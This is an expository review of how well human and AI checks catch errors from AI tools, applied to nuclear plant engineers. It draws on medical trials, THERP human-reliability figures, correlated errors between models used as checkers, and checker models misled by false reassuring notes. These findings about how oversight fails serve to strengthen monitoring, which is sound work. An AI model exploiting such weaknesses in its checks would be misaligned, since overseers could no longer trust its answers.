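The best contrary evidence from real clinics is a trial of a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed visits by 2,069 patients to 111 specialists. Two-thirds of the patients first spent about three and a half minutes answering the chatbot's questions. The chatbot then wrote a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, and the specialist read it for about 15 seconds before the consultation. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes with these reports, compared with 4.4 minutes without them.

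The researchers worried that busy specialists would simply adopt the chatbot's assessment. They tested whether a statistical classifier could tell from a specialist's notes whether the patient had used PreA, and it did little better than guessing. The notes also did not differ significantly in any of the five areas compared, which included diagnosis, tests and treatment. If the specialists had been copying the reports, the notes should have differed.

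However, the researchers had the specialists read each report on the patient's own phone to stop them copying it into the notes. Many notes also had blank sections, which made differences harder to find. A doctor could still accept a wrong diagnosis from the report and write it up in her own words. The trial didn't plant errors, so it couldn't measure how many the specialists would have caught. They clearly paid some attention to the chatbot's opinion, since 63 of the 111 named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features. Tao and colleagues do show that doctors can use an AI report under severe time pressure without their notes becoming copies of it.

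Some doctors rely on AI too little. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 US physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only ordinary references scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access must have ignored or failed to get much correct advice. Goh and colleagues suggested that some had asked poor questions or stuck to their first impression, but didn't test either explanation.

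A more recent study found a clearer benefit from a tool that works much like an AI search tool. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. In some of these, an assistant listened, searched more than 1,000 clinical guidelines and displayed possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The unassisted doctors weren't allowed to look anything up, which favoured the assistant, and the researchers' listed affiliations include the company that makes it.

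Many studies of automation bias don't measure how often people would make the tool's mistakes without its help. Here the researchers could, because the assistant also ran unseen during the unassisted consultations. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who couldn't see it reached the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% for doctors who could. The difference was not statistically significant. But the 38.8% figure shows that a doctor who agrees with an AI tool's wrong answer wasn't necessarily misled by it, because difficult cases can lead both to the same mistake.

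AI has also improved results in large trials with real patients. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy trial in which doctors with AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors without it. In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts greatly reduced dangerous prescriptions. A tool can therefore make professionals more accurate overall even while making them less likely to catch its mistakes.

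### From alarms to written answers

The attention explanation should apply to AI search tools, because it depends on how reliable the automation has been and how much else a person has to do. Nuclear engineers, mechanics and GPs all have other work to do. The Lahore trial adds direct evidence that written advice can mislead trained people. But it tested diagnosis, which is a different task from looking up a torque limit and much harder to check.

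Sánchez suggests that this ease of checking explains why AI has helped more with images than with diagnosis in general. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, but to check a written diagnosis she has to redo much of the reasoning. If he is right, engineers would likewise be more likely to catch an error in an answer that gives one torque limit beside the relevant line of the procedure than in a troubleshooting plan for a pump. This is plausible, but no trial has tested it.

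The effect of omissions is harder to predict. The breast-screening readers had the whole mammogram in front of them and still missed cancers that the AI hadn't marked. An engineer reading an AI answer can't see a bulletin that the answer leaves out, so she could well do worse. But she knows that manufacturers issue bulletins, and she may look for one if she has kept the habit of checking.

Many people also suspect that a wrong answer is more convincing in fluent prose than as an alarm or a number. Sánchez calls this a plausible concern but found no study that tested it directly. A fair test would give people the same wrong torque limit as a bare number and in a well-written paragraph, and count how many opened the procedure to check it in each case.

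The largest gap in the research is that none of the experiments with planted errors followed an engineer or a mechanic through months of correct answers from a search tool. They lasted for a few dozen cases at most, and Dratsch and colleagues gave only ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones began. A plant could study this longer period by logging which citations people open and how long they spend on the page, then comparing their first month with their sixth. It would have to allow for people who open fewer pages because they have learned the limits by heart.

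## How many errors does a human check catch, and when is it worth its cost?

An engineer who occasionally misreads a citation can still catch most of an AI search tool's mistakes. An error gets into the work only if the tool gives a wrong answer and she misses it. If she asks n questions, the tool gets a proportion e of the answers wrong, and she misses a proportion m of the wrong ones, the number of errors that escape is

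n × e × m

Suppose a plant's engineers ask an AI search tool 1,000 questions and 3% of its answers are wrong. If the engineers miss 10% of those 30 wrong answers, they catch 27 and accept 3.

The formula is correct if m is the share of this tool's errors that these engineers miss. Plant staff rarely know that number, so they have to start from how often people miss errors in general. That works only if the check is independent, meaning that whatever caused the tool's error doesn't also make the engineer more likely to miss it.

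### How often checkers miss errors

The US nuclear industry has had estimates of this kind since the early 1980s. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann developed the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) for the NRC, and the final version appeared in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. THERP is the most widely used method for estimating human error, according to course slides from Idaho National Laboratory. An analyst breaks a job into steps, looks up an error probability for each, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and combines the results.

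The handbook includes estimates of how often a checker misses another person's error:

| Type of check | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| Routine check without written materials | 20% |
| Routine check with written materials | 10% |
| One-off check when something has alerted the checker | 5% |
| Check with active participation, such as taking a measurement | 1% |
| Second checker on a routine task | 50% |

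No row covers AI answers, but the pattern is useful. An engineer who only reads the tool's paragraph is like the checker without written materials. If she looks up the valve in the document index and finds the limit herself, she is more like the checker who takes a measurement.

The handbook gives each estimate a range from one-fifth to five times its value, so a 10% miss rate could be anywhere from 2% to 50%. In the example, the check would miss between 0.6 and 15 errors. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) explains that these ranges come from judgement and that most of the handbook's error rates come from similar tasks outside nuclear plants.

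Idaho National Laboratory warns its students against using an error rate from the wrong kind of task. For example, a concert pianist who made mistakes at the rate THERP gives for routine, repetitive work would play between 12 and 40 wrong notes in a movement with 3,996 keystrokes.

### What happens when a check is dependent

Swain and Guttmann also provided formulas for checks that aren't independent. They start from N, the chance that the checker would miss an error if the check were independent, and raise it according to the level of dependence. The table applies them to the 30 wrong answers, with N at 10%:

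| Dependence | Chance of missing an error | Result | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 3 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | about 4 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 23% | about 7 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 16 or 17 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 30 |

Each formula is a weighted average. At high dependence, for example, the checker is certain to miss half of the errors and has her usual chance of missing each of the rest. At low dependence, the share she is certain to miss falls to one in 20.

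Extra care therefore achieves little when dependence is high. If the engineers took enough care to cut N tenfold, to 1%, an independent check would let through 0.3 errors instead of 3, but a highly dependent check would still let through about 15.

These formulas describe people doing related tasks. Applying them to an engineer and an AI search tool is only an illustration, because nobody has measured which level of dependence fits. The trial of nurses' independent double checks allows a rough comparison. Single nurses missed about 34% of the planted errors and pairs missed about 22%. If the first nurse in each pair did as well as a nurse working alone, the second missed about two-thirds of the errors the first had missed, which is almost exactly what the formula for high dependence gives. But the first nurse may have made less effort than a nurse working alone, in which case the second missed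 a smaller share than this.

#### What makes a check dependent

The NRC's SPAR-H is a simpler method derived from THERP. Analysts use its worksheet, reproduced in Kelly and Boring's (2009) course for NRC staff, *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, to rate the dependence between two tasks by whether the same crew performs both, whether they are close together in time, whether they happen in the same place and whether the second brings new cues. Two tasks by the same crew at the same time and place have complete dependence. If a different crew does the second task later, dependence is low.

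For an AI search tool, we would also need to ask whether the checker has already seen the answer and relies on the passages the tool retrieved. If a colleague from another department checked the torque limit the next day, the check would count as low dependence under the worksheet. But if he opens only the tool's three citations, he can't find the manufacturer's bulletin that the tool missed, so dependence is complete for that error.

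The level can therefore differ from one error to the next. Suppose the cited pages contradict 20 of the 30 wrong answers, and the other 10 are wrong because of a document the tool didn't retrieve. An engineer who opens every citation but misses 10% of the errors visible there lets through 2 of the 20 and all of the other 10. She misses 12 errors, or 40%, although she is as careful as the engineer who missed 3. She may also miss more of the visible errors because she has seen the tool's answer first, like a nurse doing a primed check.

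#### Adding more signatures

A plant might respond by asking more people to sign. In the SPAR-H worksheet, the third error in a sequence has at least moderate dependence and the fourth at least high dependence. If the tool's wrong answer is the first error and the engineer's miss is the second, her colleague's miss is the third and a supervisor's is the fourth. If the engineer's check is independent, 3 of the 30 errors get past her. At moderate dependence, about 0.7 errors then get past her colleague, and at high dependence about 0.4 get past the supervisor. If all three checks were independent, only 0.03 errors would escape. The extra signatures still help, but the final error rate is more than ten times what the plant would calculate by assuming independence.

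Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, are sceptical about adding checks after every failure. They reviewed checking at a British company licensed to run nuclear facilities, where checking errors made up a large proportion of human failures. Two-person checks had become superficial, and operators had come to take independent verification less seriously. Some people assumed their colleague would spot any mistake, and some were reluctant to challenge someone senior to them. Watson and Sides found no evidence of how effective the nuclear industry's standard types of check are, even though the industry relies on them heavily.

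### Rare errors are easier to miss

In many experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The miss rate we have used so far does not account for this, because we assumed it stays the same regardless of how many errors there are to find.

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published in *Nature* the best-known experiment on how often people miss rare targets. People looked for tools in cluttered pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in 100 did. Later work suggests this happens because people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner and want more evidence before they decide that something is a target.

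Some of the effect may come from careless key presses, since people who get used to pressing "no" may press it before they can stop themselves. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff repeated this kind of experiment but let people correct their previous answer, and the effect largely disappeared. But when Wolfe and two colleagues used harder pictures of luggage in 2009, people still missed many rare targets even though they could correct their answers.

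Radiologists can miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same set in a separate session, with cancer in half the cases, they missed 12%. However, a 2003 laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues found no significant change in radiologists' accuracy on chest X-rays as abnormalities became rarer, down to 2% of cases. Those readers knew they were being tested, which may have kept them searching.

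Searching a picture is different from comparing a number with a procedure. A 2018 experiment by Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock was closer to office work. People handling email were worse at spotting malicious messages when these made up 1% of the email than when they made up 20%. No comparable experiment has tested engineers checking AI answers, but it would be unwise to assume that the effect doesn't apply to them.

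Suppose the plant buys a better tool that gets 0.3% of answers wrong, and the share of errors the engineers miss rises from 10% to 30%. Out of 1,000 answers, 3 are wrong and the engineers miss an average of 0.9, compared with 3 with the old tool. The number of errors falls to a tenth, but the number missed falls only to about a third.

The better tool is still clearly an improvement, because even if nobody checked its answers, only 3 errors would escape, as many as with the old tool and a good independent check. This is the best argument for relaxing checks as tools improve. But the argument holds only if the plant has measured the 0.3% error rate, and a plant that stops checking may not notice if the rate rises.

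### When does a check pay for itself?

A check costs time every time, but it helps only when the answer is wrong and the checker catches it. If d is the proportion of wrong answers she catches, L the average loss from a wrong answer that escapes and c the cost of a check, the check is worth doing when

e × d × L > c

For the first tool, e is 3% and d is 90%. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, a three-minute check costs $5. The break-even loss is 5 / (0.03 × 0.9), or about $185, which is the cost of the about 37 checks engineers need to catch one error.

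The better tool has an error rate of 0.3%, and the engineers catch 70% of its errors, which raises the break-even loss to about $2,380. They spend nearly 24 hours checking for each error they catch. High dependence also makes checks less worthwhile. With the first tool, it halves the detection rate to 45%, which doubles the break-even loss to about $370 because each check takes just as long.

An engineer who asks when a meeting took place can probably skip the check. A wrong torque limit could cost far more than $185. If it leads to a leak and a 1,000-megawatt reactor shuts down for a day, the owner loses 24,000 megawatt-hours, worth $960,000 at an assumed price of $40 each. Even if one wrong limit in 1,000 caused such a shutdown, the average loss per wrong limit would be $960. That loss would easily justify the $5 check with the first tool, but would not be enough on its own to justify it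 with the better one.

That result depends heavily on the guess of one in 1,000. If the true figure were one in 100, the check would be worth its cost with either tool. The plant must also count injuries and damage to safety equipment, which are harder to price than lost electricity. An engineer with a legal duty to verify must do so whatever the formula's result. The formula is more useful for deciding which checks to spend the most time on, since five minutes on a torque limit may do more good than five minutes on the plant's correspondence.

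### When checking uses up the time saved

An AI search tool saves time overall only if checking its answer is quicker than doing the search by hand. Suppose a manual search takes S minutes, the tool takes T minutes to use, and the engineer needs V minutes to check each of k documents. The time she saves is

S − T − kV

If a manual search takes 30 minutes, the tool takes one and checking each document takes five, the tool saves 19 minutes on an answer drawn from two documents. An answer drawn from six documents takes a minute longer than the manual search.

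She loses more time if the check fails and she has to search by hand. If this happened with a third of the answers, it would add an average of ten minutes per answer. The tool would then save time only when an answer drew on three documents or fewer. Five minutes per document is also optimistic if she has to compare the documents with one another.

Checking adds less work if the user would have read the documents anyway. The mechanics who found a manual page in 18 seconds needed that page to do the job, so reading it took no extra time. Similarly, an engineer who must read all six documents to write a safety evaluation still benefits from a tool that finds them in a minute.

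Experiments with doctors have not clearly shown that AI saves time. In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians with GPT-4 took a median of 519 seconds per case and those with ordinary references took 565, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, much the same team gave 92 physicians cases about how to manage a patient's care. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it but took about two minutes longer per case.

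### What if the tool is more accurate than the checker?

A checker can also change a right answer to a wrong one. Let r be the proportion of wrong answers that she corrects and f the proportion of right answers that she spoils. Her check improves the results only if

e × r > (1 − e) × f

With the first tool, an engineer who corrects 90% of the errors fixes 27 of the 30 wrong answers. But if she also wrongly changes 5% of the 970 right answers, she adds about 48 errors, and the plant would have been better off without her check. Her check reduces the number of errors only if she wrongly changes fewer than one right answer in 36. With the better tool and a 70% correction rate, the limit is about one in 475.

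Checkers can replace right answers with wrong ones, and this problem gets worse as tools improve, because there are fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. It matters less when the checker has an authoritative source. An engineer may well remember torque limits less accurately than the tool reports them, but if she compares the tool's answer with the current procedure, she will seldom replace a right number with a wrong one. A doctor who disagrees with an AI's diagnosis often has no such document to settle the matter.

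Goh and colleagues' trial tested whether access to a chatbot helps doctors. It did not test whether doctors spoil correct answers when they review them, although it is the usual evidence that people can make an AI's results worse. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while doctors scored about 75% with or without it, but the doctors never saw the answers that scored 92%. The researchers had given GPT-4 each complete case, with instructions refined over several attempts, whereas the doctors had to decide for themselves what to ask.

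The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4. Most of the points were for listing plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps. A language model can write long lists in seconds, while the doctors typically finished five cases in the hour they had. GPT-4's score came from only three attempts at six cases, so its 16-point lead over the doctors who didn't use it has a wide confidence interval, from 2 to 30 points. GPT-4 also relied on people having already examined the patients and written up the relevant findings.

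#### Newer results

The gap between doctors using AI and AI alone was smaller in later trials. In the 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. In another 2025 trial, by Everett and colleagues, 70 clinicians and a specially designed GPT system each assessed a case. The system then compared the two assessments and pointed out disagreements. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for those using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but neither group that used it scored significantly lower.

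These clinicians benefited much more from AI than those in the 2024 trial, perhaps because they saw the system's full assessment without having to ask the right question. But they did no better than the AI alone, so there is no sign that their review improved its answers on average. Written cases also leave out some of what a doctor contributes in a clinic, such as noticing that a patient hasn't understood a question.

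In a broader 2024 review, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI and found a similar pattern. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than both when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate. Most of the AI systems tested were much weaker than today's language models, so cases where the AI is more accurate are probably more common now.

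A human check can still be useful when it lowers average accuracy. If a doctor introduces several harmless errors into an AI's answers but catches one fatal dose, her accuracy score falls but her patients are better off. A fair test would weight each error by the harm it could do, as the break-even formula does, but most of these experiments only counted or scored the answers.

### Does an AI's list hide what it left out?

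A checker can look up a torque limit or a dose. But safety engineers also have to list everything that could go wrong with a machine, and no document contains the complete list. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that an engineer who starts from an AI's list will find fewer of the hazards missing from it than she would have found alone. For example, if the AI lists collisions and mechanical faults for a robot that looks after elderly people at home, the engineer might not think about how a person with dementia would react to a warning light.

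Siddique puts numbers on this argument. He supposes that an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. If she reviews the AI's list, four things reduce her chance of finding a hazard it missed:

- The AI's categories narrow what she thinks of, leaving 80% of her ability.
- She spends most of her effort checking the list, leaving 30% for her own search.
- She doubts hazards that the AI didn't mention, and keeps only 70% of those she finds.
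- Managers expect AI to save time and give her 60% of the usual hours.

Multiplying these leaves her with about 10% of her normal ability, so she finds about 9% of the hazards the AI missed. Together they find 68% of all the hazards, well below the 85% she would have found alone.

Siddique compares this with his calculations for three other ways of working. Three engineers and the AI find 88% if they work separately and then combine their lists. One engineer and the AI find 90% if she completes her own list before asking it for additions. If the AI only helps with tasks such as formatting, the figure is 84%.

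The calculations don't support such precise comparisons. Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured the four reductions in safety engineering. His figures also assume different numbers of people and different amounts of time. The table shows what his formulas give when we change one assumption in each:

| Way of working | Siddique's result | Changed assumption | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
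| AI first, then human review | 68% with one reviewer | Three reviewers | 73% |
| Separate work, then combined | 88% with three engineers | One engineer | 84% |
| Engineer first, then AI | 90% with normal hours | 60% of normal hours | 67% |

Time matters most. Siddique applies the 40% cut in hours only when the AI goes first. If the engineer who goes first gets the same cut, her result drops from 90% to 67%, slightly below that of the engineer who reviews the AI's list.

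The formula for separate work also contains a mistake. With one engineer it gives 84%, but she finds 85% alone, and adding the AI's list to hers can't remove any hazards she found. The formula's allowance for hazards that everyone misses conflicts with Siddique's starting figure of 85%. With three engineers, the AI adds less than a quarter of a percentage point, so nearly all of the 88% comes from having three people.

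Siddique also calculates what share of hazards the AI must find before reviewing its list is no worse than working without it. He reports 74%, but his formula gives 84%. The correct figure strengthens his warning, since the AI would have to be almost as good as the engineer.

Existing experiments suggest that his reductions are too severe. Before any cut in hours, they leave the engineer with about 17% of her ability to find what the AI missed. The British mammogram readers in the eye-tracking study kept about 55% of their ability to find cancers that the AI missed. If the engineer kept 55% and worked normal hours, reviewing the AI's list would find about 81% of the hazards, roughly four percentage points fewer than she would find alone. The 55% figure was at least measured, but ten readers looking for tumours are a weak basis for predicting how engineers will list hazards.

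Siddique's basic argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If an engineer writes her list of hazards before using the AI, the ones she found stay on it even if the AI omits them, unless she later removes them because of the AI's output. She can then use the AI to find hazards she missed. But her own analysis takes as long as it did without the tool, and she also has to check whatever the AI adds.

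## Which working rules and tool designs keep checking effective?

An engineer who has stopped opening citations probably knows she should open them, so another reminder is unlikely to help for long. Her plant could instead change how the tool presents its answers and what she has to do before she signs.

Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a US think tank that supports nuclear power, proposed a set of such changes at a conference in Pittsburgh in July 2026. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) is about people who use AI to review safety evidence, often over several months. Stein accepts that this work has advantages over handling a cockpit emergency. Reviewers have time to think, they must write down their reasons, and other people usually review the same submission afterwards.

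But Stein argues that slow work has its own dangers. After months of good answers, reviewers get used to the tool, and when it reports nothing, they take that as evidence that nothing is wrong. They lose the skill of reviewing without it, which they need to notice its failures. Responsibility also spreads, until each reviewer assumes that somebody else has checked. As an example of oversight in name only, he cites the US Patriot missile crews who shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war in 2003, killing three people, after the system had wrongly classified the aircraft. A later analysis partly blamed training that had put too little emphasis on checking the classification independently.

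Stein proposes five controls:

1. For safety-significant findings, a qualified reviewer forms an initial assessment before seeing the AI's output.
2. The tool displays its uncertainty, assumptions and limits prominently.
3. Every finding links to the documents and requirements behind it.
4. Staff regularly do some of the work without AI.
5. A named person answers for each judgement, and managers monitor how reviewers behave, partly by planting errors.

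He takes most of his evidence from aviation and medicine because nuclear regulators have little experience with AI-assisted review. He doesn't test the controls himself, and some of them have much better support than others.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements but misidentified that ingredient in about a quarter of the meals.

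Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others used a forcing design, which made them choose for themselves first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With a forcing design, those figures were 48% and 27%. People without any AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, so forcing recovered a bit less than half of the accuracy lost when the AI was wrong.

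The three forcing designs had similar results, so a plant might get much of the benefit from a one-click button. Users found these designs more complex, but their trust in the system and their wish to use it didn't differ significantly between forcing and ordinary explanations. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) therefore overstates the result slightly when it describes users as giving the lowest ratings to the most effective designs.

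Users can also misjudge which design helps them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. The Assumptions design reduced over-reliance the most without adding mental effort, but users thought the What If design was more helpful. A plant that lets its engineers vote on a design may therefore choose a less effective one.

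The evidence from doctors is less encouraging. In the trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), clinicians who gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's took about a minute longer per case, or about a minute and a half longer excluding those who didn't follow the instructions. Overall scores were similar, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. However, the researchers planted no errors, and the AI generally did better than unaided clinicians. Deciding first can protect people from bad advice, but it may also make them slower to accept good advice.

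Who went first also affected the AI's answers. Clinicians who went first pasted their diagnoses into the tool along with the case. Although the model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% in the group where the AI went first. An engineer who has already found a torque limit should therefore leave it out of her question to the AI.

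An engineer has to look up a torque limit before she can form an opinion about it, so a 30-second wait would help only if she used it to open the procedure. A better design might show the relevant page first and the written answer only when she clicks for it. This design would need a trial with planted errors, because she might learn to click straight away.

### A traffic light for doubtful answers

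The best evidence on displaying uncertainty comes from a 2026 trial in Lahore, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 physicians trained in using AI diagnosed six written cases and could read advice from ChatGPT (GPT-5.1). As in the 2025 Lahore trial, the researchers put serious errors into the advice for three cases.

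One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light. According to the trial's registration, the colour was to depend on the average of three ratings of confidence in the advice, one each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green if all three models were completely confident.

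Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The real effect could be nearly twice as large, or too small to matter much. Flawed advice had lowered scores by about 14 points in the 2025 trial, so the signals may recover about half of that loss, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The same physicians saw both the light and the accuracy figure, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed.

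A warning light would also be less informative in ordinary work than in the trial, because far fewer answers are wrong. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half the answers are wrong, as in the trial, about eight in nine red lights are justified. If only 3% are wrong, 1,000 answers produce 24 justified red lights and 97 false ones. An engineer who finds that four out of five red lights are false alarms may stop taking them seriously.

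#### Why use models from different families?

A model checking an answer is more likely to repeat a mistake and approve it if the answer came from a model in the same family. Models in a family share much of their design and training, usually because the same company made them. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared models on questions about images. The correlation between two models' results, which would be 1 if they always got the same questions wrong, averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families.

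Using different model families therefore helps, but their errors still overlap a lot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Better models may therefore be less useful for checking one another than their accuracy suggests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that AI judges' errors stayed correlated even when the judges were each company's higher-tier models.

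Some studies probably exaggerate how much AI models' errors overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster will have been wrong in the same direction. A torque limit is already in a document, so unpredictability can't explain why two models both get it wrong.

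In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer.

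A checking model can also rely too much on another tool. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked 11 versions of AI models to look for security flaws in computer code, with notes that supposedly came from analysis software. False notes saying the code contained a necessary safeguard lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms about a missing safeguard never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the safeguard and find it. Instructions to be sceptical didn't reliably help. When each note was first checked against the code in a separate request, one model regained 12 points of accuracy, while another improved less clearly.

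A plant that uses a second model to check torque limits should not show that model a reassuring line such as "no manufacturer's bulletins apply". If the plant uses several models, it could give less weight to those that tend to fail together. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), this weighting worked better than a simple majority vote.

The Lahore signals may have worked partly because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. The three models might not have made those mistakes, so they had a good chance of spotting them. They would probably miss more of the errors that language models make on their own, because they are likely to make the same ones. If the engineer's tool gives all three models a superseded procedure, they may all give 60 foot-pounds high confidence because that number is on the page, and she will see a green light.

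### Links, and checks that software can do

AI search tools already provide the links that Stein wants in his third control. He points out that links are useful for more than checking one answer. If a plant discovers a superseded procedure in its collection, it can use them to find every work instruction that relied on that procedure. But there is little reason to think that links alone keep people checking, since the engineer always had them and stopped opening them.

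Software can open the cited sources every time. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) explains why this may be more useful than measuring a model's uncertainty. A model can be confidently and consistently wrong, and the most direct way to detect this is to compare its answer with outside evidence.

Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built software that checks AI-written drafts for a German expert who writes damage reports on medical devices. It extracts the dates, numbers and identifiers from a draft and uses fixed rules to look for each one in the source material. It accepts a date written in a different format but flags a serial number with one wrong character. Whole sentences can't be matched exactly, so the software measures how similar they are in meaning to the source.

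In tests with deliberate errors, the fixed rules caught 83% of altered values and 90% of missing ones. Comparing sentences caught 72% of false statements and only 65% of missing ones. In a separate test, one expert wrote three reports with the whole system and three without it. He finished 30% faster with the system, although his final review took twice as long. This test was very small, and it can't show whether he relied on the software's flags and stopped looking for other mistakes.

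A nuclear plant could use the same method on its torque limits. The software would search the cited procedure for "60 foot-pounds" and the valve's number, then compare the procedure's revision number and date with the plant's index of current revisions, which would catch the superseded procedure. The check takes little enough computation to run on every answer, and the tool could block any limit from an old revision.

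The software can look up each cited paper or report in a database. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of AI citation checkers, suggests such a lookup for 30 false references that two models both missed.

A match still doesn't prove the answer is right. The software would approve 60 if that number appeared in the row for a different valve, or if the model had left out "for dry threads". It also can't find a bulletin that nobody linked to the valve. A plant could handle some of these cases by keeping a table of bulletins for each valve, but someone would have to maintain it.

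### Does working without AI preserve skill?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months or so before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

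The study only compared two periods, and other things changed between them, so what looks like a rapid loss of skill may have other causes. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed time for people on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled, so the doctors may have been busier and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found without it in the earlier period. Since this AI usually increases detection, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

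A longer Japanese study did not find the same decline. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years. Those who already found many adenomas got better at finding them without AI, and the others didn't get worse. But the research team included developers of the AI system, and one centre may not be typical.

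Adenomas may also be the wrong thing to count. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. It suggests the AI may distract doctors with tiny growths. The patients weren't randomly assigned, so differences between the two groups might also explain the result.

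The Polish results also raise doubts about whether occasional practice is enough. After the AI was introduced, the doctors still did 47% of the colonoscopies in the study without it. If they lost skill within three months despite this much practice, an exercise every few months would be even less likely to prevent the loss. The study gives no reason to require such exercises if the doctors didn't lose skill.

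Neither study involved document search, where skills may fade more slowly or matter less. A plant can still use AI-free work as a test. Once a year, for example, it could ask engineers to find ten limits without the tool. If several can no longer find the index of bulletins, the plant should give them more practice before the tool next fails.

### Planting errors on purpose

Stein's last control starts with naming a person who is accountable for each judgement. The evidence for this is mixed. Accountability reduced errors in an experiment with students but made no significant difference in one with pilots. Managers also can't tell from a name whether the person checked, so Stein wants them to monitor behaviour.

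One of his measures is how often reviewers change the AI's findings. A falling rate is hard to interpret because it could mean that the reviewers have become careless or that the tool has improved. A plant can tell which by inserting a known number of errors and checking how many the reviewers catch.

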